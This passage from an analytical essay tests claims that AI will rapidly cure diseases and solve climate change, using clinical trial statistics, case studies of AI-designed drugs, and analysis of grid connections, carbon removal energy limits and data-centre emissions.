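The stage lengths, for 2011 to 2020, come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The pass rates come from a 2021 report by the trade association BIO and two data companies, which covered 9,704 drug programmes. Multiplying the four rates gives OpenAI's 7.9%. The costs, in 2013 dollars, are estimates by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues. OpenAI's figure of 8.3 years originally comes from a study by Dean Brown and colleagues of innovative drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The stages in the table add up to 10.5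 years, partly because they are averages and the 8.3 years is a median, which a few very slow drugs raise less.

Newer figures are worse. IQVIA (2026), which runs clinical trials and sells data about them, reports a median clinical development time of 10 years in 2025. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the chance of approval at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, the lowest it has recorded. Like Scannell, Norstella blames the decline on harder diseases and stronger competition. Companies also use early biological signs to drop weak drugs sooner, which lowers the pass rate but saves money.

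Drug reviews became faster after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Review now takes up a small part of the total time, so abolishing it would bring the average drug to patients only about a year sooner.

Based on the table's figures, the trials behind one approved drug cost about $1.2 billion, most of it spent on drugs that fail. Estimates of the full cost vary widely. *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning* contrasts DiMasi's estimate of $1.4 billion, or $2.6 billion including what investors could have earned elsewhere, with an estimate of $648 million for cancer drugs by Vinay Prasad and a colleague.

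Better science could help most in Phase II. If AI doubled the Phase II pass rate to 58%, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many approved drugs, and the trial cost of each approved drug would fall by about 30%. But each drug would still take just as long to reach patients.

### A vaccine in eleven months

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how fast this process can go. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their mRNA vaccine within two days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. A Phase III trial of 30,000 people began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

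Design took two of those 342 days, so an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. The two-day design relied on years of earlier laboratory work. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had already identified the spike protein as the target and found two small changes that hold it in the right shape for the immune system to recognise. Others had spent decades learning how to get mRNA into cells.

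Governments saved time by taking on financial risk. A company normally waits for the results of one phase before paying for the next, and it doesn't produce a drug in bulk until approval looks likely. In 2020 Moderna prepared for Phase III while still following its first volunteers, and factories made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Regulators also reviewed the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

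The remaining delays were mostly biological. Participants needed two doses four weeks apart, and then some of them had to catch the disease. Moderna's first analysis used 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. Those cases accumulated quickly only because the virus was spreading widely. The FDA also wanted half the participants to have at least two months of safety follow-up after their second dose.

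*Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found a median clinical development time of 7.3 years among medicines registered in Europe. The two fastest were COVID-19 vaccines, at eight months each. Amodei thinks the mRNA vaccines arguably should have taken about two months. Giving two doses four weeks apart and then observing participants for two months takes three months, so a two-month approval would have meant accepting less safety data, and probably also treating antibodies in the blood as proof of protection.

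The vaccines show that an ordinary trial programme contains years of avoidable waiting. But not every drug could necessarily be developed this quickly, because few diseases produce enough cases in four months to show whether a drug works, and governments couldn't spend billions of dollars on each of the thousands of drugs in development.

### Do weak drugs make trials slow?

Amodei's more general explanation for slow trials is that most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to tell whether a drug does more good than harm. If AI produced drugs with large, obvious benefits, he argues, trials could be much quicker, perhaps about a year from start to finish.

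The statistics support part of this. Suppose a trial measures something that varies between patients, such as blood pressure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual standard of proof, each group needs about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

patients, where δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary anyway. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the error takes four times as many. A drug with half the effect needs half the error to stand out. Conversely, doubling the effect cuts the trial to a quarter of its size.

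The table applies this to a trial that recruits 20 patients a month and follows the last patient for either one year or five.

| Effect of the drug (δ/σ) | Patients in both groups | Time to recruit | Total with one-year follow-up | Total with five-year follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 40 months | 52 months | 100 months |
| 0.4 | 200 | 10 months | 22 months | 70 months |
| 0.8 | 50 | 2.5 months | 14.5 months | 62.5 months |

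A drug four times as strong needs a sixteenth as many trial patients. Its trial is about 3.6 times as fast with one year of follow-up, but only 1.6 times as fast with five years.

The median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients in 2025, according to IQVIA. If each of three trials takes that long, recruitment accounts for about four of the ten years of clinical development. Stronger drugs could save much of that time, but they wouldn't by themselves shorten the gaps between trials, which IQVIA also lists as a cause of delay.

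Data on cancer drugs fit Amodei's argument fairly well. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared drugs that doctors matched to patients, for example by a mutation in the tumour, with drugs for broader groups. Matched drugs usually have larger effects. The clinical phase took a median of 58.8 months for the matched drugs and 93.5 months for the others. The FDA took about six months to review either kind.

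The clinical development of adagrasib, which blocks a mutated form of KRAS, a cancer gene that drug designers had failed for decades to target, was among the fastest in recent years. It took 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. The FDA first approved the drug based on tumour shrinkage in a trial of just over 100 lung cancer patients, without waiting to see whether they lived longer. Among drugs for rare diseases, the median development time was 7.2 years for those that looked promising enough to get FDA fast-track or "breakthrough" status and 8.2 years for the rest.

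### What a stronger drug can't shorten

Teslo's best evidence that better drugs don't guarantee quick trials comes from osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, and their responses to drugs predict people's unusually well, so 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage trials. Companies must show that a drug prevents fractures, which are uncommon, so a typical Phase III trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

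A stronger drug would help here too, but the trial would still be large. When a trial counts events such as fractures, its power depends on how many occur. It needs about 630 fractures to detect a 20% reduction and about 65 to detect a halving. If 1% of untreated patients a year have the kind of fracture the trial counts, testing a drug that prevents 20% of fractures takes roughly 23,000 people over three years. Testing one that prevents half takes about 2,900 people over three years, or 8,700 over one. A company could therefore finish the trial sooner by recruiting more people, unless the drug takes several years to strengthen bone.

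Teslo adds that long trials influence which diseases companies work on. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. In blood cancers, 92% of approvals relied on early signs of benefit, compared with about half in solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. If AI made every drug better but trials didn't change, companies would probably focus even more on diseases whose trials give quick results and neglect ageing and other conditions that develop slowly.

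A reader replying to Teslo on Asimov Press argues that nobody would insist on 15 years of studies for a chronic disease drug if it made every patient perfectly healthy by every measure within a few months. That is right for diseases that make people visibly ill, but it doesn't help with prevention, because people who might develop Alzheimer's disease in 20 years are already healthy when they start treatment.

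Rare harms are a separate problem, because the chance of noticing one depends on how many people take the drug, not on how well it works. If none of n treated patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The 800-patient trial in the table gives the drug to 400 people, so it could miss a harm that affects one in 130. The 50-patient trial gives it to only 25 and could miss a harm that affects one in nine. Finding a harm that affects one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 treated patients. The COVID-19 vaccine trials were too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, that doctors recognised only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

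Regulators can deal with this by approving a very effective drug after a small trial and monitoring the people who take it. That is a good trade-off for a fatal disease, but much less attractive for a pill that healthy people would take for decades.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

In August 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market. But several had produced results in patients, and AI's contribution to these drugs varied a lot.

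AI contributed most to rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Software from Insilico Medicine identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and generated the molecule. Insilico reported going from the target to a drug candidate in 18 months and reaching Phase I in under 30 months. In a Phase IIa trial, a small early test of whether a drug works, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

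The difference is promising, but the groups were tiny. Judging by the spread of the results, each group would need about 40 patients under the formula above. Patients also live with this disease for years, so 12 weeks can't show whether the drug keeps them alive longer.

The evidence for zasocitinib is stronger, but AI contributed less to the drug. It treats psoriasis by blocking TYK2, an immune protein that geneticists had already linked to the disease. The biotechnology company Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger used physics simulations and machine learning to choose which molecules to make, and the Japanese drug company Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion up front. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two Phase III trials. More than half the patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks. Psoriasis suits quick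 trials because doctors can see the benefit within months.

The third case is a personalised melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck, which had a Phase III result in August 2026. Doctors remove the tumour, and a laboratory compares its DNA with the patient's healthy DNA. An algorithm predicts which of the tumour's mutations the patient's immune system is most likely to recognise, and Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine that encodes up to 34 of them. In an earlier trial of 157 patients, those who received the vaccine with the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab had a 44% lower risk of recurrence or death than those on pembrolizumab alone.

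Transformer reports that many people in Silicon Valley took the August result as evidence that AI now discovers cancer vaccines, and calls this "a huge stretch". Machine learning matters here because nobody could choose the mutations by hand for thousands of patients. But Moderna first tested the vaccine in people in 2017, long before ChatGPT, and trials took up most of the nine years since. A trial that counts recurrences can't finish until enough tumours have come back.

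For AI-designed drugs as a group, the evidence is best for Phase I. IQVIA found that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed it in the most recent three years. If that rate replaced the 47% in Norstella's figures and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 10.6%. But Phase I mainly tests safety, and some of the extra drugs that pass may fail later. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes among the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase I, but only 4 among the 10 that had finished Phase II. That 40% success rate in Phase II is above the usual 29%, but with one fewer success it would have been 30%.

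### Will cancer be a relic by 2036?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors with a video in which Amodei says cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*). Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, adds that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate. According to Transformer, there are over 200 different cancers.

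Amodei had been more careful before. In his 2024 essay, he counted his timeline only from the arrival of powerful AI and allowed that some rare and difficult cancers might persist. In August 2026 he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people consider deceptive, and that the answer was to actually cure it. Anthropic's founders also made a milder claim in their letter to investors than the one in the video, writing that AI could "potentially" cure these diseases.

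The trial figures make the video's timetable very hard to meet. At the median of 8.3 years, a drug must enter Phase I by the middle of 2028 to reach patients by November 2036. If better drugs and faster trials cut that to four years, the deadline moves to late 2032. Researchers would need to find effective treatments for most of the 200 or so cancers by then. Doctors also usually wait at least five years before calling a cancer patient cured.

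The death rate from cancer has been falling by about 2% a year, according to Amodei's essay. A century at that pace would cut it by 87%, so even if a century of progress happened in one decade, about 13% of today's death rate would remain. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which better drugs can't speed up.

The most informative critic is Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026), a Chinese report of his November interview with the Financial Times, gives his forecast. He expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8, but thinks this reduction will take a decade to achieve. He also hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

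Novartis has found that AI saves the most time before human trials begin, where it can cut up to two years from a stage that takes four on average. Narasimhan thinks people understand only about 5% of what happens in the body, so models have much less to learn from in biology than in programming. He thinks filling that gap will take longer than AI companies expect and will still require tests in animals and then in people. The change could be much larger later on, he says, if researchers could predict confidently how a drug would behave in people, because regulators might then ask for fewer trials.

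His forecast amounts to drugs arriving 1.5 times as fast and succeeding 1.5 times as often. Both would be historic improvements for an industry whose timelines and success rates have been getting worse, but they fall far short of the tenfold speed-up in Amodei's essay. Narasimhan's 5% is only an estimate, and he may be extrapolating too much from how his own company works now. But he knows both industries, and his figures fit the evidence on trials much better than Amodei's.

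### Changing the trials

Since so much of the delay is in trials, changing how they work could matter more than improving the drugs. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for such changes. She wants many more small, early trials, because they show how a drug behaves in people and provide the human data that AI models lack. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the organisers notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan first. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites start giving patients the drug about twice as fast.

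For later trials, the most valuable change would be better surrogate endpoints. A surrogate is an earlier measurement, such as bone density, that predicts an outcome patients care about, such as a fracture. Researchers spent 12 years getting the FDA to accept bone density for osteoporosis trials, succeeding in December 2025. Teslo says the obstacles were institutional, not scientific. Companies kept their trial data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit all of them, and the official process was slow and opaque.

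Regulators have good reason to be careful with surrogate measures. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats predicted sudden death. In a later trial that tracked deaths, patients taking the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on placebo.

Amodei also calls for reform in *Policy on AI Exponential* (June 2026), which asks regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions in place of some tests, so that regulators can adopt the methods as soon as they work. The methods include predicting whether a drug is toxic, choosing the dose, finding new surrogates and using "synthetic control arms", which replace a placebo group with data from earlier patients or a model. If a model predicted perfectly how untreated patients would fare, a trial would need only a quarter of the usual number of people.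 The danger is that the earlier patients may differ from the new ones in some way that nobody recorded.

Teslo and Amodei agree about surrogates, but Teslo emphasizes running more human trials, while Amodei emphasizes getting regulators to require less from them. Transformer points out that their plans are somewhat circular, because AI could help validate surrogates that would speed up trials, but the data for this must come from trials that run at today's pace. Old trial data could start the process if companies shared it.

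In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and human tissue. In June it created vouchers for selected drugs, which it promises to review within one to two months, and in December it approved its first AI tool for use in drug trials, which helps doctors assess liver disease. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) supports the agency's approach of testing whether a model is credible for the particular decision it informs, but says the work needs to move much faster. Most of these changes affect review or the period before human trials, so on their own they would save perhaps a year or two.

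The boldest change is for diseases too rare for a normal trial. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had developed for his particular mutation in only six months. Later that year FDA leaders proposed a pathway for approving such treatments based on results from a few patients and a clear biological explanation. AI could be very useful here, because each patient needs a new design and doesn't have to wait for a long trial. But the pathway suits only diseases with a single known genetic cause, which excludes most cancer, heart disease and dementia.

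### Cures that don't reach people

Amodei argues that medicine has an advantage over other technologies because people generally use drugs once they exist. This is mostly true in rich countries but much less true of the world as a whole. Several diseases with cheap cures still kill many people. Tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024, although a six-month course of inexpensive antibiotics cures most patients. Malaria killed about 600,000, mostly young African children, although a course of treatment for a child costs a dollar or two.

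Hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, is an especially clear case because a very effective cure already exists. A twelve-week course of tablets cures over 95% of patients, and the cheapest generic versions cost about $60. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that about 240,000 people died of the disease in 2022. By then only 36% of the people living with the virus had been diagnosed, and only 20% had received the tablets. Finding everyone with the virus and treating them with the existing tablets would have cured about 76 more of every hundred infected people, while a perfect drug given to the same patients would have cured about one more.

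Software can help with some of this. Programs that read chest X-rays already find likely tuberculosis cases in places without enough radiologists, and AI could help plan where to send nurses and supplies. New treatments can also be easier to deliver if they are shorter, since patients are more likely to finish a short course. Someone still has to pay for the tests and tablets and get them to people who may live a day's journey from a clinic.

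Egypt, which had one of the highest rates of hepatitis C in the world, has shown how quickly drugs can reach patients. Its government negotiated low prices for the hepatitis C drugs, which came onto the market in 2013, and encouraged local companies to make them. Between October 2018 and April 2019, it tested nearly 50 million people and offered free treatment to everyone with the virus.

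## Inventing clean technology and building it

Climate change, like hepatitis C, has remedies that people already know how to make. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a plan for cutting the energy system's emissions to net zero by 2050. In the 2021 version, technologies not yet on the market supplied nearly half of the cuts needed in 2050. In the 2023 update, their share fell to about 35%, and technologies already on the market supplied the rest.

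Most of the missing technologies are for heavy industry and long-distance transport. MIT Technology Review (2021) lists batteries that store far more energy, clean hydrogen for factories, biofuels for aircraft and equipment that cheaply captures carbon dioxide from chimneys. The IEA's *Promising new technologies face market uncertainty in pivotal moment* reports that these two sectors receive only 17% of the money for demonstration projects.

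Even this 35% doesn't depend entirely on new knowledge. Steelmakers usually use coal to remove the oxygen from iron ore, which produces carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, producing water instead, and engineers know how to build plants that use it. But the IEA's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* (2025) estimates that early commercial plants running purely on hydrogen will cost 50 to 140% more than conventional ones. Since 2020 companies have announced enough near-zero-emission steel plants to supply about 5% of today's production. According to the IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels*, investors have made a final commitment to only 5% of that capacity. Inventing better designs could reduce the extra cost, but somebody also has to pay for the first expensive plants.

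### Searching for materials and steering machines

AI can help most directly with the search for new materials. A solid-state battery, for example, needs a solid that lets lithium ions through but blocks electrons. Chemists can list millions of candidate compounds, but calculating one compound's properties from quantum mechanics can take hours. An AI model trained on earlier calculations estimates the same properties in a fraction of a second. Researchers use it to discard most of the list, then run the slow calculations on what remains.

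Microsoft and a US government laboratory used this approach to narrow 32.5 million possible battery materials to 23, according to SolarQuarter's *AI's Power Surge* (2024). Scientists in Sweden cut a list of 45 million molecules to nearly 4,600. This saves a great deal of calculation, but chemists still have to make the remaining candidates, and the dispute over the A-Lab's products shows that they may struggle even to confirm what they have made. The IEA also names missing data as a major obstacle.

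Perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper, would be a good target. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* says people have made less than 0.01% of the possible perovskites, and that one that was stable and easy to manufacture could speed the spread of solar power. However, a solar panel has to survive outdoors for about 25 years. Manufacturers estimate its lifetime by exposing it to intense heat, damp and light for a few months. Like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, this test may not predict the long-term outcome.

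The same IEA analysis found that technologies such as lithium-ion batteries, air conditioning and solar panels took an average of more than 30 years to go from invention to first commercial sale, and 20 more to reach a mass market. If AI cut the 30 years to three and changed nothing else, the whole process would take 23 years instead of 50. Even with that large improvement, a battery invented in 2027 would reach most customers only around 2050.

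AI has helped control experimental fusion machines. The most common type, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold a gas so hot that it would damage any wall it touched. The gas moves quickly, so a controller must adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained an AI controller by trial and error in a simulator, then used it to run all 19 control coils of a real tokamak. Two years later, a Princeton-led team trained a system to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it.

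These advances remove one of several obstacles. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) reports that fusion's fuel cycle and materials are still not ready for large-scale use. A power plant would have to produce most of its own tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and its walls would have to withstand years of bombardment by neutrons. Simulations can narrow the choice of wall materials, but engineers need to expose samples to neutrons to find out how the materials age.

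AI can bring quicker benefits by improving existing equipment. Grid operators limit the current in a power line because current heats the wire and makes it sag. They have often set a fixed limit that assumes a hot day with little wind. With sensors and forecasts, software can work out how much current the line can safely carry at any given moment, which is usually more than the fixed limit. The IEA estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts (GW) of capacity on existing lines worldwide.

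In buildings and factories, software can adjust pumps, fans and chillers more precisely than fixed rules can. Jerry Luo and colleagues tested an AI controller on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings in 2022 and measured energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The IEA thinks energy savings of 8% are possible in light industry, such as electronics manufacturing, by 2035 if AI spreads widely.

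### Could AI save billions of tonnes a year?

The economist Nicholas Stern led the best-known attempt to add up such savings. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2035 AI could keep yearly greenhouse gas emissions 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes below what they would otherwise be. For comparison, energy use released 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*.

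| Sector | Yearly saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | Up to 20% more output from the same solar and wind capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Raise the market share of alternative proteins from 8–14% to somewhere between 18% and 50% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | More shared journeys and cheaper electric cars |

Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each technology would be in 2035, with and without AI. They converted these ratings into market shares using past adoption of similar technologies. The method assumes that AI will improve the ratings, for instance by finding proteins that taste better, and does not estimate how likely this is. The data are not public, and most of the researchers work for Systemiq, a consultancy.

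Two of the assumptions look generous. The output of a solar panel depends mainly on sunshine, and software can recover only what is lost to faults, poor planning or a grid that can't take the power. In most countries those losses are probably well below 20%. More than half of the upper estimate comes from alternative proteins, which assumes people would change what they eat very quickly.

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from eight sources, including the paper by Stern and colleagues. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. About 97% concerned older or narrower kinds of AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, but most of the growth in AI's energy use comes from general chatbots and similar tools. Joshi concludes that companies can't use the benefits of the older or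 narrower kinds to excuse the emissions from these general tools.

That is a fair criticism of how companies advertise AI, although it would be weaker if general-purpose models started designing batteries themselves. Joshi didn't test the calculations by Stern and colleagues, and misreports one of their results as a 36% cut in global emissions. They wrote that AI could move emissions 36% closer to an ambitious target path.

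The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* is more cautious. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, if people overcome the barriers to adopting them. If emissions fell in proportion, they would fall by about 1.1 billion tonnes a year, a third of Stern and colleagues' lower estimate. But the IEA counts only known applications, so its estimate leaves out inventions such as a radically better battery.

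### When the clean option is cheaper

Amodei hopes that cheap clean technology would overcome many political objections to cutting emissions, and the history of solar power and batteries partly supports him. The IEA reports that about 80% of the world's solar and wind power now costs less than power from coal or gas. Battery prices have fallen by 75% since 2015, and electric cars made up about a quarter of car sales in 2025. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* notes that the fastest-improving clean technologies have spread much faster than projected in scenarios based on government policy.

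When solar power was expensive, governments had to persuade voters to pay for it, but once it was cheap, people bought it for their own benefit. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 GW of solar panels, mostly because households and businesses wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Many put the panels on their own roofs, so they didn't need a national climate policy or a new power line.

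The United States is a harder test, because its government has turned against clean energy. A 2025 law sped up the end of tax credits for renewables, and the administration has introduced other policies to slow construction. Even so, S&P Global (2026) expected the country to add a record 78 GW of generating capacity in 2026. Developers planned only 6.3 GW of new gas plants for the year, according to the US Energy Information Administration, so most of the new capacity must be solar, wind and batteries.

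But political opposition still slows construction. In 2025, the IEA lowered its forecast for renewable capacity in 2030 by 5% because of policy and regulatory changes. Bloomberg Government's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026) reports that slow grid connections, scarce supplies and regulation delayed 59 GW of American projects by an average of 19 months.

Thinking alone didn't make solar panels cheap, either. Their price has fallen by roughly 20% each time total production has doubled:

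new price = old price × 0.8^(number of doublings)

A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which cuts the price by almost 90%. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found in 2018 that research was the main cause of the fall in panel prices before 2001, but larger factories mattered more afterwards. AI could bring some of those savings sooner by designing better panels and factories. This would probably be harder with steel plants, which companies build one at a time, so production doubles far less often.

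A cheaper technology also has to replace fossil fuels to help the climate. In *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh describes a simulation in which the MIT professor John Sterman assumed that AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster, but it displaced wind and solar as well as coal and gas, so warming hardly changed.

### Waiting to connect

A developer who wants to build a large power plant in the United States must apply to connect it to the grid. Engineers simulate how the plant's power would flow to see whether it would overload any equipment, and the developer may have to pay for upgrades. If one project drops out, the expected flows change, and engineers may have to repeat the studies for other projects.

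At the end of 2025, projects with a total capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting to connect to the US grid, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the latest count by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is more than the capacity of all the power plants operating in the country. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The typical project took well over three years to get a connection agreement and more than five to start operating.

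The queue is getting shorter. It peaked at nearly 2,600 GW in 2023, and a separate count by S&P Global (2026) put it at 1,740 GW in June 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 35 months for those withdrawn in 2025. Much of this improvement is probably due to new federal rules that aim to remove weak projects earlier. The shorter queue is mixed news for the climate, because the capacity of waiting solar projects fell by 19% in 2025 while that of gas projects rose by 86%.

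The studies are cognitive work, and many grid operators are already adopting AI and other software to do them faster. If every agreement were instant, a five-year project might take about two years. This is one of the best opportunities for AI in climate because it doesn't depend on a new discovery. But projects also need land, permits, buyers and finance, and over 40% drop out even after signing an agreement.

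Permits take years too. US federal environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, and in 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for most new ones. AI could draft the statements in days, but biologists may have to survey wildlife in different seasons, and opponents can still go to court.

Power lines take even longer. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries, and that buyers can wait up to four years for a large transformer. The SunZia line, which carries wind power 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, spent far longer in planning than in construction. Developers proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023. American engineers still knew how to build the highest-voltage lines, but the country built about 350 miles of them a year from 2020 to 2023, down from 1,700 a year in the early 2010s,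 according to the consultancy Grid Strategies.

### Waiting for old equipment to wear out

Even a perfect invention spreads only as fast as people need new machines. Suppose steel furnaces last 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace them only when they wear out. Owners would then replace one furnace in 40 each year. If AI produced a better clean furnace tomorrow, the design were free, and every buyer chose it, half of all furnaces would use the new design after 20 years and all of them after 40.

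The wait could be longer in practice, because many of the world's furnaces are fairly new. The IEA's 2020 plan for the steel industry put the average age of blast furnaces at about 13 years. If their ages were evenly spread between 0 and 26, no furnace would wear out for 14 years, and half would still be in use after 27 years. Faster invention still helps, because a design that arrives ten years sooner brings the whole schedule forward by ten years.

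Owners will close a working steel plant early if a new one can make steel for less than the old one costs to run. Suppose an old plant makes steel for $500 a tonne, of which $100 covers the cost of having built it. The owner has already spent that money, so only the other $400 matters in deciding whether to keep the plant running. A new plant that makes steel for $450, including construction, would be the cheaper choice once the old plant needed replacing, but its cost would have to fall below $400 to justify closing the old plant early. Governments can reduce the price cut needed by taxing carbon or paying owners to close old plants.

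The delay matters more for climate change than for most problems because carbon dioxide accumulates. Warming depends roughly on the total ever released, so cleaner equipment in 2050 can't undo earlier emissions. Only removing carbon dioxide from the air could do that.

### The least energy that carbon removal needs

The IEA now considers some carbon removal unavoidable if warming is to return to 1.5°C, but calls the technologies expensive and unproven at scale. One method, direct air capture, blows air over a chemical that binds carbon dioxide, then usually heats the chemical to release the gas for storage. AI could look for better chemicals, but none could reduce the energy required below a physical minimum.

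Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, and separating a thinly mixed gas takes work however clever the method. The minimum for each mole, a standard quantity of molecules, is approximately

work = R × T × ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and x is the gas's share of the air. At 25°C, or 298 kelvins, and with x at 0.000425, the answer is about 19,200 joules. A tonne of carbon dioxide contains about 22,700 moles, so capturing it takes at least 436 million joules, or about 120 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

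Removing 10 billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of current energy emissions, would therefore need at least 1,200 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is 4% of the 28,600 TWh of electricity the world used in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The world could supply that much, but real plants need much more. In 2022 the IEA estimated that the two main designs need 5.5 to 9.5 billion joules per tonne (about 1,500 to 2,600 kWh), mostly as heat. Removing 10 billion tonnes would then take energy equal to between half and nine-tenths of the world's electricity use.

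Better chemistry could close much of this gap. A process that needed five times the minimum energy physics allows would use about 6,000 TWh to capture 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or a fifth of the world's electricity. But no discovery could reduce the amount of air that has to be filtered. Each tonne of carbon dioxide is spread through about 1.3 million cubic metres of air, enough to fill 500 Olympic swimming pools, so companies would still have to build an enormous number of fans and filters. Some of the first large air-capture and clean-steel projects have already needed emergency funding or cut jobs.

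### What AI adds to emissions

AI also uses energy. The IEA reports that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world total, and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people have moved to much more demanding tasks. An AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

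AI and data centres still emit fairly little, roughly 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from energy, according to Walsh. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, while Stern and colleagues give a range of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes by then. On the IEA's numbers, AI could cut emissions by about three times what data centres emit. But those savings depend on thousands of companies changing how they work, and data centres will use the electricity whether or not that happens. The energy companies that the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as their biggest barrier to using AI.

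Economic growth could matter more than data centres. If AI makes people richer, they will probably buy more, travel more and use more energy. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, cancelling about a third to all of the 3% that AI might save. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) simulated a world economy that AI eventually makes 25% larger, and found that without stronger climate policies, expected warming by 2100 rose from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) also emphasises such effects, which Stern and colleagues leave out. Growth does less harm where the extra energy is clean, so the outcome depends largely on how fast people can build clean power.

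Data centres compete for some of the same grid connections and equipment. Because connections are slow, US developers are planning their own gas plants. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Some of these projects will never be built, as The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* points out, but a gas plant that opens could run for decades.

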